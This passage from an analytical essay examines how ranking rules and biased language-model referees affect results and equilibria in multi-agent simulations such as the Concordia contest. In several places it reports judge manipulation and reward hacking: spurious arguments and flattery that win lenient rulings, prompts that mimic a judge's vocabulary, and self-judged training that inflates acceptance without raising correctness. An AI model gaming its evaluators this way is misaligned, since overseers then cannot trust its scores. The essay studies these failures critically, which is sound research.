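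Elo would roughly follow total wins, which are 17 for A, 13 for C and 12 for B. The same results therefore put A first under two rules and C first under another, while the agents tie under Copeland.

The contest's own rankings also depended on the ranking rule. The last column of the next table uses an experimental form of maximal lotteries that doesn't average the runs of a scenario before comparing agents. An equals sign marks a tie.

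| Agent | Elo | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Maximal lotteries | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1= | 1 | 2= |
| FluffyAgent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Super Agent | 3 | 6 | 1= | 2 | 4= |
| CGCal | 4 | 2= | 8 | 4 | 13 |
| Loss Aversion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4= |
| V2V | 7 | 2= | 6= | 3 | 9 |
| Rational Agent | 16 | 14= | 14 | 15= | 16= |

The choice of rule also affected who reached the final. V2V missed the final under Elo but would have qualified under Copeland or maximal lotteries. CGCal, which won the contest, would have missed the final under ranked pairs or the method that keeps runs separate. Under Elo, the fifth agent was only 4 points ahead of the sixth, which gives it a 50.6% chance of winning a comparison between them.

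The ranked-pairs column may contain a mistake. MegaMind's Copeland score of 25 means that it beat all 25 other agents, and ranked pairs always puts such an agent alone in first place, but the published column has it tied with Super Agent. The scores in that column also add up to 325, the number of pairs among 26 agents, as Copeland scores always do. They may therefore be Copeland scores from a different set of comparisons.

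### The leader drops to last place

In the final, the five entries and Rational Agent played with each other. MegaMind had come first in the held-out scenarios but now had the lowest Elo rating, while CGCal rose from fourth to first:

| Agent | Elo in the first phase | Elo in the final | Place in the final by voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGCal | 1564 | 1561 | 1 |
| FluffyAgent | 1577 | 1538 | 2 |
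| Loss Aversion | 1562 | 1533 | 3 |
| Super Agent | 1566 | 1476 | 5 |
| Rational Agent | 1477 | 1459 | 6 |
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 | 4 |

CGCal's ratings in the two phases are almost equal but represent different performances, because ratings average 1500 over all 26 agents in the first phase and over only the six finalists in the second. Relative to the finalists' average, CGCal rose from 8 points above to 61 above, and MegaMind fell from 32 above to 67 below.

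CGCal wins under Elo, Copeland, ranked pairs and maximal lotteries, which all give the same top three. MegaMind is last under Elo but fourth under the three voting rules. Its Copeland score shows that it beat both Super Agent and Rational Agent. An agent can do this and still have the lowest Elo rating if its wins are narrow and its losses heavy. For example, suppose each pair of finalists had 20 comparisons. If MegaMind won 11 against each of those two agents but only 5 against each of the top three, it would have 37 wins out of 100. Super Agent would have 44 if it won 9 against MegaMind, 11 against Rational Agent and 8 against each of the top three.

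Chance could explain MegaMind's 24-point lead over CGCal in the first phase, which corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons. It would take about 840 independent comparisons for a lead of that size to equal two standard errors. CGCal's 128-point lead in the final corresponds to winning 68%, and would take about 32. Smith and colleagues don't report how many runs each pair of finalists played, and runs of the same scenario are not fully independent.

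The change of order among the top five could also be due to chance. If all five entries were equally good and the final order were random, the earlier leader would finish fourth or fifth, as MegaMind did, two times in five. Participants complained that the public leaderboard changed often during development, which also suggests a lot of noise.

The organisers designed most background players around simple patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness or conditional cooperation. MegaMind contained several "expert" personalities and picked the one it judged best against its opponents. This could work well against players with an obvious pattern and badly against finalists that were also trying to work out their opponents' strategies. CGCal instead looked for common ground with the other players while tracking its own expected profit, an approach that may depend less on classifying them correctly.

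This explanation fits the result, but it was proposed afterward and nobody has tested it. A test could run MegaMind and CGCal many times in the same scenarios, first with the background players and then with the other finalists. If the change of co-players explains the reversal, MegaMind should earn more than CGCal in the first set of runs and less in the second.

The published figures aren't enough to distinguish this effect from chance, because five similar agents could have produced much the same rankings by luck. Smith and colleagues also calculate a combined Elo rating over both phases and treat CGCal's first place, with 1546 points, as confirmation. But that rating includes the final's results, so it isn't an independent check.

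### What an equilibrium test would need

CGCal won the cross-play tournament, but in a market where everyone used it, a player might still gain by switching to something else. To find out, an analyst would need each player's average payoff in specific profiles.

In a four-player scenario with interchangeable roles, testing whether it is an equilibrium for every player to use CGCal requires only six of the 126 possible profiles. All four players use CGCal in one profile, and one player switches to a different finalist in each of the other five. Running each profile ten times in each of 14 such scenarios would take 840 runs. Scenarios with distinct roles, such as worker and boss, would need more profiles.

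The analyst also has to decide how to combine the scenarios. Each entrant chose one agent before knowing which scenarios it would play, so the natural payoff is an average over scenarios. The minimum and maximum assigned to each scenario affect how much it counts in that average, so different values could change which agent is the best reply.

The data should also identify the scenario of each run, so that the bootstrap can resample whole scenarios, and include the transcripts, so that a different referee can rescore them.

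Most of what a replication needs is already available. Smith and colleagues have released the entrants' agents, the scenarios and the evaluation scripts, and a replication could run them with the same language model and version of Concordia that the contest used.

### Overfitting and newer models

Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher on the development scenarios than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. The held-out scenarios may also have been harder, since some included background players who offered no opportunity to cooperate. The organisers also changed the evaluation model during the contest, so teams' development scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

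Using a single model made the contest fairer, but the results may not apply to other models. Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, so a good design may have included code that kept a weak model on task. That code might add little to a 2026 model.

There appears to have been no later Concordia contest and no published rerun of the 14 scenarios with a newer model. A stronger model would probably match its actions to its words better, but it might not cooperate more. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites a 2025 study by Li and Shirado in which models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas. It also cites work by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which reasoning models became free riders in repeated public goods games.

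Rerunning all 25 entries with a current model would show whether the contest ranked general strategies or ways of coping with Gemma 2. If CGCal's search for common ground still won, that would be much stronger evidence for the strategy than its 2024 win.

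## How often language-model referees err, and in whose favour

The Concordia rankings may depend partly on a language model's judgement. How much that matters depends on how often such judgements are wrong and which agents the mistakes help. The best measurements of these mistakes come from tabletop games, simulated software and role-played conversations.

If a player uses variant v, we can write its score in a run as

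score = intended payoff + b(v) + noise

The noise averages out over many runs, but the bias b(v) does not. If b is the same for every variant, it doesn't affect comparisons between them. If it differs, the referee favours some variants over others. For example, a referee that adds 0.05 to a merchant's score only for long explanations favours Persuader over Plain.

Errors can also depend on a player's seat or character, but random seating turns these into noise.

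### Ruling on an action

In the tabletop game Call of Cthulhu, players describe their actions in ordinary language, and a human referee called the Keeper decides whether an action needs a dice roll. Risky actions need a roll, while routine ones succeed without one. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on this decision.

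GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the test situations, and experienced players checked them. Each situation comes with four versions of the player's statement, which makes 5,376 samples in total. In one, the player wants to jump from a wet roof to a balcony across a wide gap. The last column shows how often the models wrongly waived the roll, averaged over all 22 models and all situations that required one:

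| Wording | In the rooftop example, the player | Roll wrongly waived |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Tries to jump across | 3.6% |
| Risk left out | States that the jump succeeds | 6.8% |
| Claimed expertise | Mentions being a scout who is used to rooftop chases | 9.6% |
| Spurious reasoning | Argues that surface tension in the rain will double the distance | 17.1% |

Every situation appears in all four wordings, so differences in the situations' difficulty can't explain the pattern. Any player can benefit from the 3.6% error rate for plain wording, but the additional 13.4 percentage points for spurious reasoning depend on how the player writes.

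The models made the opposite error, demanding a roll for a routine action, in only 0.08% of cases. But Chen and colleagues designed the routine situations to contain no risk, so this figure doesn't measure how often the models are too strict in borderline cases.

The study counts every waived roll as an unearned success. However, the prompt also required models to waive the roll for impossible actions, which failed automatically, and their answers had no separate field for success or failure. Some of the waived rolls may therefore have been failures, because the model classed the absurd physics as impossible. The 17.1% figure is an upper limit on how often spurious reasoning led to an unearned success.

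If every waived roll counted as a success, a character with a 50% chance on the dice would succeed 51.8% of the time with plain wording and 58.5% with spurious reasoning. This 6.7-point difference is half the 13.4-point difference in waived rolls because the character would have passed half of those rolls anyway.

The models differed greatly, and newer ones were not reliably better:

| Model | Released | Plain | Claimed expertise | Spurious reasoning |
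|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 9.9% | 13.3% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 8.3% | 19.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2.7% | 5.2% | 19.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.7% | 18.9% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 3.0% |

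Spurious reasoning was the most effective wording against 17 of the 22 models, but claimed expertise worked better against Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The bias b(v) therefore depends on the referee as well as the variant, and a different referee can favour a different style of writing. The two models that Chen and colleagues classed as reasoning models did no better than the others.

The rates also depend on which model wrote the situations. Models failed on 17.0% of the samples written by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2.1% of those written by GPT-5.4. Even with plain wording, they wrongly waived rolls at rates of 6.7% on Gemini's samples and 0.3% on GPT-5.4's. An analyst therefore can't apply the 17.1% to another simulation, although the finding that spurious arguments help is likely to be more general.

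It is less clear whether the finding extends to social games. Chen and colleagues excluded persuasion, fast talk and intimidation because human Keepers disagree about when such attempts should work. A referee that accepts a bad argument about friction may also accept one about wages, but nobody can count its errors without an agreed correct ruling. In a strike meeting, a good speech is also supposed to affect the outcome, so the referee has to judge whether it would persuade those particular workers, not whether the argument seems convincing to the referee.

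Referees can also be too strict. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated game master for a simplified version of Dungeons & Dragons, in which a separate language model checks whether each action fits the rules and the story. This model refused to let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts have no physical body. It also refused to let a female character explore alone but allowed a male character to do so.

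That last error depends on the character, not on how the player writes. Assigning characters at random would spread it evenly across variants, but a variant that always played women would do worse for reasons unrelated to strategy.

Nine experienced players tried the system, and each had at least one action rejected. Three doubted whether the rejections were legitimate, and six thought the checks were fairly easy to get around. The same referee can therefore block legitimate actions and let forbidden ones through.

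Berlaimont and colleagues also tested eleven ways of persuading the judge to allow a forbidden action, including begging, flattery and lying about the rules. The judge usually ruled against the action, but Llama 3.3 as judge allowed it much more often than Gemma 2 did. Both models date from 2024, so the difference is more informative than the rates.

### Updating the world

After allowing an action, the game master has to record its consequences. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this step, using 400 samples from 167 simulated software systems, such as one for managing a mutual fund. The model receives the system's current data, a command, and the code that carries it out, and must predict the reply the user will see and every change to the data. Running the code gives the correct answer.

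In 100 of the samples, the command changes nothing, either because it fails or because it only looks something up. On these, all seven models got the resulting data right at least 99% of the time. On the other 300, their accuracy ranged from 10.0% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 23.0% (Qwen3.5-397B).

Liu and colleagues also built a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes:

| Changes required | Data entirely correct, worst to best model |
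|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

Some large updates are simple, so accuracy doesn't fall steadily as updates get larger. In the original samples, most of the large updates that at least one model got right either repeated one change many times, such as blocking every date in a range, or copied new values straight from the command.

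The models ran with reasoning switched off in the main test. Switching it on raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 10.0% to 19.0% on samples with changes but left GPT-5.4 at 22.7%. With reasoning on, the models ranged from 19.0% to 24.7%, so reasoning didn't solve the problem.

The scoring marks a whole answer wrong if any value is wrong, and some values, such as the exact time at which the code ran, are impossible to predict. In one sample, Qwen3.5-397B identified all five fields that had to change but failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. A game master running a simulated fruit market wouldn't need that precision.

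This explains only some of the failures. GPT-5.4 failed on 202 of the 250 samples with three or more changes, and 28% of those failures involved a value that depended on when the code ran. Even if it had got all of those samples right, it would still have failed on 58% of the 250.

Many of the errors would also be hard to notice. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reply to the user was exactly right in between 50% and 64% of the failures on these larger updates. In the fruit market, a similar error would be a message telling Omar that he had bought the apples for 3 coins, while the program left his balance at 10. Neither Omar nor an analyst reading the conversation would see anything wrong, but after he sold the crate to his customer for 6, he would appear to have gained 6 coins instead of 3.

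Different models can make the same mistake, so two referees that agree may both be wrong. In a sample about returning equipment, four models entered the same plausible but incorrect status. In another, four models rejected three valid wildlife observations, and three of them gave the same false reason, that ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 were invalid.

These commands contain no persuasive language, so the study doesn't test whether a player's writing affects the errors. But the error rate depends on what the player does. A merchant who combines cash, fruit and a promise of future delivery creates more changes to record than one who sells only for cash. Liu and colleagues found that, when models failed on larger updates requiring new records, they left out such records in 68% to 79% of cases. A game master that left debts out of its records in the same way would favour variants that buy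 on credit.

The percentages themselves probably don't carry over to a simple sale, because a sale in Concordia changes a few quantities and most of the new values follow directly from the agreed price. In other ways, *EnvSimBench* is easier than a social simulation. It gives the model the complete rules, and every sample starts from correct data, so errors can't build up.

*Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) provides some evidence that explicit rules help. Language models had to predict the result of each move on a small grid. They were less accurate when the prompt described the rules only minimally, and many of their errors were at the edges of the grid. In a social game, a comparable edge case might be a player who offers exactly as many coins as they have.

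*Orchestrated Reality* (2026) argues that errors accumulate when a model describes changes in unchecked free prose. Measurements from longer games show many errors but only a small increase over time. In *RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), eight models from 2024 ran ten-round text adventures that track numerical variables, including characters' trust in each other. In each round, the model chooses which events happen, narrates them and updates the variables, and ordinary code checks the events and updates.

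The share of rounds without an error ranged from 11% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 77% for an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models got 3% to 31% of the variables wrong. If errors in different rounds were independent, even the best model would complete ten rounds without an error only about 7% of the time. For GPT-4o, the share of rounds without an error fell only from 69% to 67% when the games ran for 25 rounds instead of ten.

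Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept accurate records in the fewest rounds, but a GPT-4o judge rated its narration the most interesting of the eight models. Yu and colleagues' simulated player chose actions at random, so their results don't show whether a skilled player could steer the errors in its own favour.

### Scoring the result

Most open-ended conversations have no objectively correct score. Researchers therefore check model judges against each other and against people.

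Zhong, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games*, did both for a game in which players try to identify a murderer among them. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100 explanations of the crime and 100 samples of role-play. The study measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

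Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.58 for the explanations and 0.47 for role-play. If two judges would agree half the time by chance, these values would mean they agreed in 79% and 73.5% of cases.

The three judges' average score had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.71 for explanations and 0.62 for role-play, which is closer to what a social simulation has to score. In 14% of the role-play samples, their average score differed from the human score by at least 3 points on a ten-point scale.

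These figures don't separate random error from bias. Two judges can disagree because each is noisy, or agree because both prefer eloquent players. Zhong and colleagues conclude that averaging several judges reduces bias, which is true of biases that differ between judges, but averaging doesn't remove a bias they share.

*SOTOPIA* (2023) is an earlier test of role-played conversations in which each character has a private goal, such as getting a good price. GPT-4 and human raters scored 200 conversations on seven dimensions. When models played the characters, GPT-4's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.71 for achieving the goal, 0.62 for financial benefit and 0.22 for keeping secrets. For keeping secrets, GPT-4's scores therefore accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the human scores.

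When GPT-4's scores differed from people's, they were more often too high, especially on secrets and social rules. This is harmless if it raises every player's score equally, but it may benefit players who leak secrets more than those who keep them.

The referee's accuracy also depended on who was playing. When people rather than models played the characters, its correlation with human scores fell from 0.62 to 0.34 for financial benefit but stayed high, at 0.78, for goals. A referee that works well on typical model dialogue may therefore be less reliable for a variant that writes differently. Human scores are also an imperfect standard, since human raters agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.503).

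Model judges can also be harsher than people. On 20 of the adventures from *RPGBENCH*, the GPT-4o judge's ratings were 0.32 lower than human raters' for interest, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.17 higher for factual consistency. Its scores for the eight models correlated only weakly with the human ones, at 0.14 for interest and 0.13 for consistency. Yu and colleagues point out that the models' scores were close together, which makes these correlations unstable.

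Judges sometimes disagree on scores but agree on the ranking. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) compared two methods of training agents for conversations from *SOTOPIA*. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 gave different scores, but all three preferred the same method. This could happen if each judge's error affected both methods equally, or if all three judges favoured the winning method's style. The paper notes that nobody had validated the other two judges against people in these conversations.

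### Checking scores against a known winner

Games with fixed rules are a better test because the correct result is known. In *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), ten models played 22 social games, including bargaining and hidden-role games such as Werewolf. The rules determined who did better, and a model judge separately scored the players on *SOTOPIA*'s dimensions. The judge's scores matched the results under the rules in 92.5% of pairwise comparisons of players, counting the judge's ties as half a match.

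This is the most encouraging result for model judges. However, if a transcript shows how the game ended, the judge can read who won instead of judging it from the quality of play. The 92.5% figure may therefore carry over to a negotiation that ends in a clear price, but it is weaker evidence that a model can judge the effect of a speech.

The judge's average scores also ranked the ten models almost exactly as the game results did, with a correlation of 0.98, so its errors did little to favour particular models overall. But the models ranged from one with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini, and many of the differences between them were large. A small bias would matter more when comparing two variants that differ only in their prompts.

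### Order, length and self-preference

He and colleagues mention three known biases of model judges. They affect different players:

| Bias | Example | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Higher scores for the merchant whose offer comes first | Whoever has that position |
| Length | Higher scores for longer explanations | Variants that write more |
| Self-preference | Higher scores for text by the judge's own model | Variants that use that model |

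Random seating turns order bias into noise, unless a variant can influence when it speaks. Self-preference and length bias stay with the variant in every run. Self-preference is less of a concern if all variants use the same language model, as in the Concordia Contest, but the variants can still differ in how much they write.

These biases don't always decide the result. On the hardest tasks in *SOTOPIA*, people talking with GPT-4 wrote an average of 16.8 words per turn, while GPT-4 wrote 45.5. GPT-4 also judged the conversations, yet it gave the people higher scores for achieving their goals, 5.95 against 4.85. A bias towards longer turns or its own output may still have narrowed the gap.

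The Call of Cthulhu study is another test of self-preference. GPT, Claude and Gemini models each ruled on statements written by a model from their own family and by models from the other two. After adjusting for the difficulty of each author's samples and each family's general leniency, Chen and colleagues found no clear sign that models were easier on their own family. These rulings were decisions about dice rolls, and a judge that rates the quality of a conversation might behave differently.

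A referee may also favour agents trained on a similar model's scores over variants without that training. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's scores to train social agents, and Zhong and colleagues rewarded their agents with a model's scores for role-play. Agents trained this way may pick up habits that the judge rewards but that don't help them in the game.

### Verdicts that go in circles

Some referees compare two performances directly instead of giving each a score. Their verdicts can be non-transitive, meaning the referee prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo in all four groups of models it compared. They generally became more common as the models got closer in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent, and the paper attributes its preferences mainly to bias.

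Better prompts may not be enough to fix this. According to *ELSPR* (2025), earlier work tried six prompt templates and achieved only limited improvements. Both papers study older models judging written answers, so the rates may not apply to a current referee in a social game.

A referee's verdicts are circular when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It is hard to tell the cause from the verdicts alone. If the cause is random error, the verdicts should change when the referee judges the same pairs again. If it is bias, the circle will persist, because the referee may prefer A to B for its length and C to A for its tone. In a payoff table, a persistent circle would look just like a real strategic relationship in which each variant beats one rival and loses to another.

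## What a biased referee does to equilibria

In an equilibrium computation, a referee's bias counts the same as a real strategic advantage. Some biases cancel out when a player compares its options, but others change which variant looks best. How much this matters depends on what the conclusion is meant to describe.

### Three objects of inference

"No firm gains by switching away from Plain" could be a claim about the refereed game, the intended game or real firms. Different evidence bears on each:

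| Object | A negotiator's payoff | What brings the estimate closer |
|---|---|---|
| Refereed game | The referee's average score | More runs |
| Intended game | The profit implied by the designer's rules | Comparing scores with known correct results |
| Situation outside the simulation | What a real firm would earn | Data from real negotiations |

The refereed game matters to someone entering a contest because the referee's scores decide who wins. But a firm choosing an agent to negotiate its contracts cares about the real situation that the game simulates.

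More runs can make an analyst more confident of a false claim about the intended game. Suppose the referee's bias raises Persuader's average payoff against Plain from 0.55 to 0.62, while Plain averages 0.60. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimates would correctly put Plain ahead about 21% of the time with 128 runs per entry, but almost never with 10,000.

The fruit-trading study by Gemp and colleagues shows how much the three objects can differ. Its first equilibrium, computed from a model's scores, favoured the instruction "submissive". But when a model had to identify which of three tones an agent's message reflected, it recognised "submissive" only 17% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Either the agents often failed to write submissively or the model failed to notice. The equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that submissive messages help the agents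 who send them, and even weaker evidence that submissive people do well. Gemp and colleagues consider it an open question whether language models are faithful enough to support conclusions about real interactions.

### Distortions that leave best responses unchanged

Suppose the referee turns player i's intended payoff uᵢ into

rᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = aᵢ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) + cᵢ(s₋ᵢ) + bᵢ(sᵢ), with aᵢ > 0

Because cᵢ depends only on what the other players do, it adds the same amount to each of a player's own strategies. A constant bonus for everyone is a special case of this. The factor aᵢ stretches or shrinks all the gaps between strategies in the same proportion. Neither changes which strategy is best, but bᵢ can, because it depends on the player's own strategy.

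Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proved that if each distorted payoff depends only on the original payoff in the same cell, any distortion outside the harmless class changes the equilibria of at least one game. It may still leave a particular game's equilibria unchanged, as a small bonus for Persuader does below.

Harmless distortions can still mislead an analyst about who is better off. Suppose the referee sympathises with anyone who has to face Persuader and adds 0.25 to that player's payoff:

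| Own variant | Other firm uses P | Other firm uses Q |
|---|---|---|
| P (Plain) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Q (Persuader) | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Plain is still better by 0.05 in the first column and 0.10 in the second, so both firms playing Plain remains the only equilibrium. But the table now looks like a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms seem to earn more if both use Persuader (0.65 instead of 0.60). An industry body that got both firms to switch to Persuader for this reason would lower each firm's true payoff from 0.60 to 0.40.

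*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) makes the general point that such terms leave the equilibria unchanged but can determine whether those equilibria are Pareto optimal, meaning no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) notes that such terms may also change the payoff a player can guarantee itself. Here, that payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

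Some methods of analysis are also affected by distortions that don't change best responses. The sympathy bonus doesn't affect the replicator equation, because it raises each variant's payoff and the population average equally. But the single-population version of α-Rank compares what two variants earn against each other. Persuader earns more than its opponent in the intended game, 0.55 to 0.50, but earns less with the bonus, 0.55 to 0.75. In simulations like those of Willis and colleagues, where the chance of being copied is proportional to total payoff, even adding the same amount to every total weakens selection, because it makes those chances more equal.

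### A bonus for Persuader

Now suppose the referee adds a bonus b whenever a firm uses Persuader, whatever the other firm does. If the other firm uses Persuader with probability q, Plain's advantage in the refereed game is

0.05 + 0.05q − b

If b is below 0.05, this is positive for every q, so Plain still dominates and the refereed game has the same equilibrium as the intended one.

If b is between 0.05 and 0.10, Persuader is the better reply to Plain, and Plain is the better reply to Persuader. A population of firms then settles at the mixture where both variants seem to earn the same. Setting the advantage to zero gives

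share of Plain = (0.10 − b) / 0.05

which is 60% at b = 0.07. With only two firms, there are also two equilibria in which one uses Plain and the other uses Persuader.

Once b exceeds 0.10, Persuader dominates and everyone uses it, at a true regret of 0.10.

| Bonus b | Share of Plain | Average payoff according to the referee | True average payoff | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 |
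| 0.06 | 80% | 0.58 | 0.568 | 0.012 |
| 0.07 | 60% | 0.56 | 0.532 | 0.028 |
| 0.09 | 20% | 0.52 | 0.448 | 0.072 |
| 0.12 | 0% | 0.52 | 0.400 | 0.100 |

In the mixed equilibria, true regret is bq, where b is the referee's bonus to Persuader and q is the fraction of the time firms use Persuader. The two variants appear to earn the same under the referee's scoring, so Persuader's true payoff is b lower than the other variant's, and firms lose that amount a fraction q of the time.

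The *Call of Cthulhu* results of Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of how large b could be. As an illustration, suppose that each negotiation turns on one such check, with even odds on the dice and a payoff of 1 for success. The 13.4-point rise in waived rolls for spurious reasoning then gives a b of about 0.067. The same calculation for individual models gives very different equilibria:

| Referee | Illustrative b | Share of Plain | True regret |
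|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.012 | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 100% | 0 |
| Average of 22 models | 0.067 | 66% | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.084 | 32% | 0.058 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.174 | 0% | 0.100 |

These figures show that plausible differences between referees can turn an all-Plain market into an all-Persuader one. They don't predict how the models would referee a negotiation. They count every waived roll as a success, and b would halve if success were worth only 0.5.

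### Searching for whatever the referee overrates

When the list of variants is fixed, a biased referee can do harm only through the variants on it. A method such as PSRO also adds new variants, each time choosing the candidate with the highest refereed payoff, which is its true payoff plus its bonus. The search therefore favours candidates with large bonuses, even if nobody is trying to exploit the referee.

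Suppose a search tries 50 prompts whose true payoffs and referee bonuses are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. On average, the winning prompt scores about 0.095 above the mean, and half of that lead is bonus. If the bonuses have twice the standard deviation of the true payoffs, they account for 80% of the lead on average. Fresh runs would remove any part of the lead due to luck, but the referee would award the bonus again.

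The problem can get worse with each round. Once the list contains a nearly optimal negotiator, new prompts can gain little true payoff, but they can still earn a larger bonus. Each new equilibrium also gives weight to variants that got onto the list because of their bonuses, so later candidates train against the wrong opponents.

Researchers have studied the same effect in language models trained to maximise a learned reward. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward first rises with more optimisation and then stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain when the reward model learns from M comparisons between responses:

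gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K measures how far optimisation may move the model from its starting behaviour, and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. Picking the best of n candidates corresponds to a K of at most ln n, so the number of candidates worth trying grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The formula doesn't apply directly to a referee that has only been given a prompt, but it does show that, beyond some point, the true gain depends on the scorer's information and no longer on the amount of search.

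Errors among the highest-scoring candidates do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared scorers that reversed the order of the best outputs with scorers that reversed the order of the worst. When the best outputs were misordered, results could look acceptable under light optimisation but collapsed as optimisation increased. Ranking the best outputs accurately was enough to guide training.

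A referee's average accuracy on ordinary transcripts is therefore weak evidence that it can guide a search. Gemp and colleagues tested their referee on two-message templates that ended in a clear acceptance, a clear refusal or a vague request for another offer. Its average error in fruit trading was 6% of the reward range, and 14% when the players agreed to a trade. The test didn't include the "angry" or "enthusiastic" messages that the search later selected. In one actual dialogue that ended with a specific counter-offer, the referee counted a trade that hadn't happened and valued one player's fruit at the other player's prices.

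Gemp and colleagues also report that players could gain only 0.009 to 0.024 by deviating from their computed strategies across three games. But these figures are based on the same scorer's payoffs, so they don't measure its errors.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how far a judge's scores can exceed accuracy. A small Qwen3 model answered school maths problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers, and trained on those judgements. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, acceptance wasn't inflated. The gap was also much smaller when the model could reason and got most answers right, since the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers.

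Prompt search can have the same effect without any training. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a revised prompt that raised the pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system became no more precise at identifying defects.

A limited search may not find the referee's worst flaw. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model against several judges with known flaws. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit a flaw, the one it exploited first had the highest product of how often the model already produced the relevant behaviour and how often the judge accepted it. In only six of those runs was it also the flaw whose behaviour the judge accepted most often. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the behaviours in the starting model, because it almost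 never produced them naturally.

This suggests that in prompt search, common habits such as flattery or confident claims are a more immediate danger than bizarre tricks. Larger searches make rare tricks a danger too. If 1% of candidate prompts exploit a particular flaw, a search of 20 candidates has an 18% chance of including at least one such prompt, and a search of 500 has a 99% chance.

Errors by the game master can also compound. In *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models*, Smith and Wellman (2023) tried to estimate payoffs without running the real simulator, using a neural network that predicted what players would observe and earn next. Prediction errors built up over each run, and the resulting game solutions were quite inaccurate. The network was still useful for training new strategies efficiently, as long as the payoffs in the table came from the real simulator.

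### A referee built on the players' model

If every agent uses the same model as the referee, the referee's preference for its own model's writing mostly cancels out. It doesn't cancel completely if a prompt like Persuader's makes an agent's writing less typical of that model.

If only some agents share the referee's model, the referee's preference for that model depends on a player's own strategy and works like b. Suppose firms choose between models X and Y, which both have a true payoff of 0.50 in every pairing. If a referee built on X adds 0.02 for its own model, the only equilibrium is for every firm to use X. With a similar referee built on Y, the only equilibrium is for every firm to use Y. True regret is zero in both cases, so a firm that followed either recommendation would lose nothing, but a forecast of which model will take over the market would depend entirely on the choice of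 referee.

The evidence for such a preference is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favour their own outputs even when they apply an explicit rubric, and more strongly when they recognise the output as their own. These results can't be converted into a value of b for a negotiation. Chen and colleagues found no clear preference of this kind in rulings on dice rolls.

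*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list. The judges showed no preference for their own selections when they didn't know who had made each one. When the selections were labeled, the judges gave higher scores to those marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another model's, regardless of who had actually made them. Mentioning in a referee's prompt which model plays which character could therefore be enough to create a bias.

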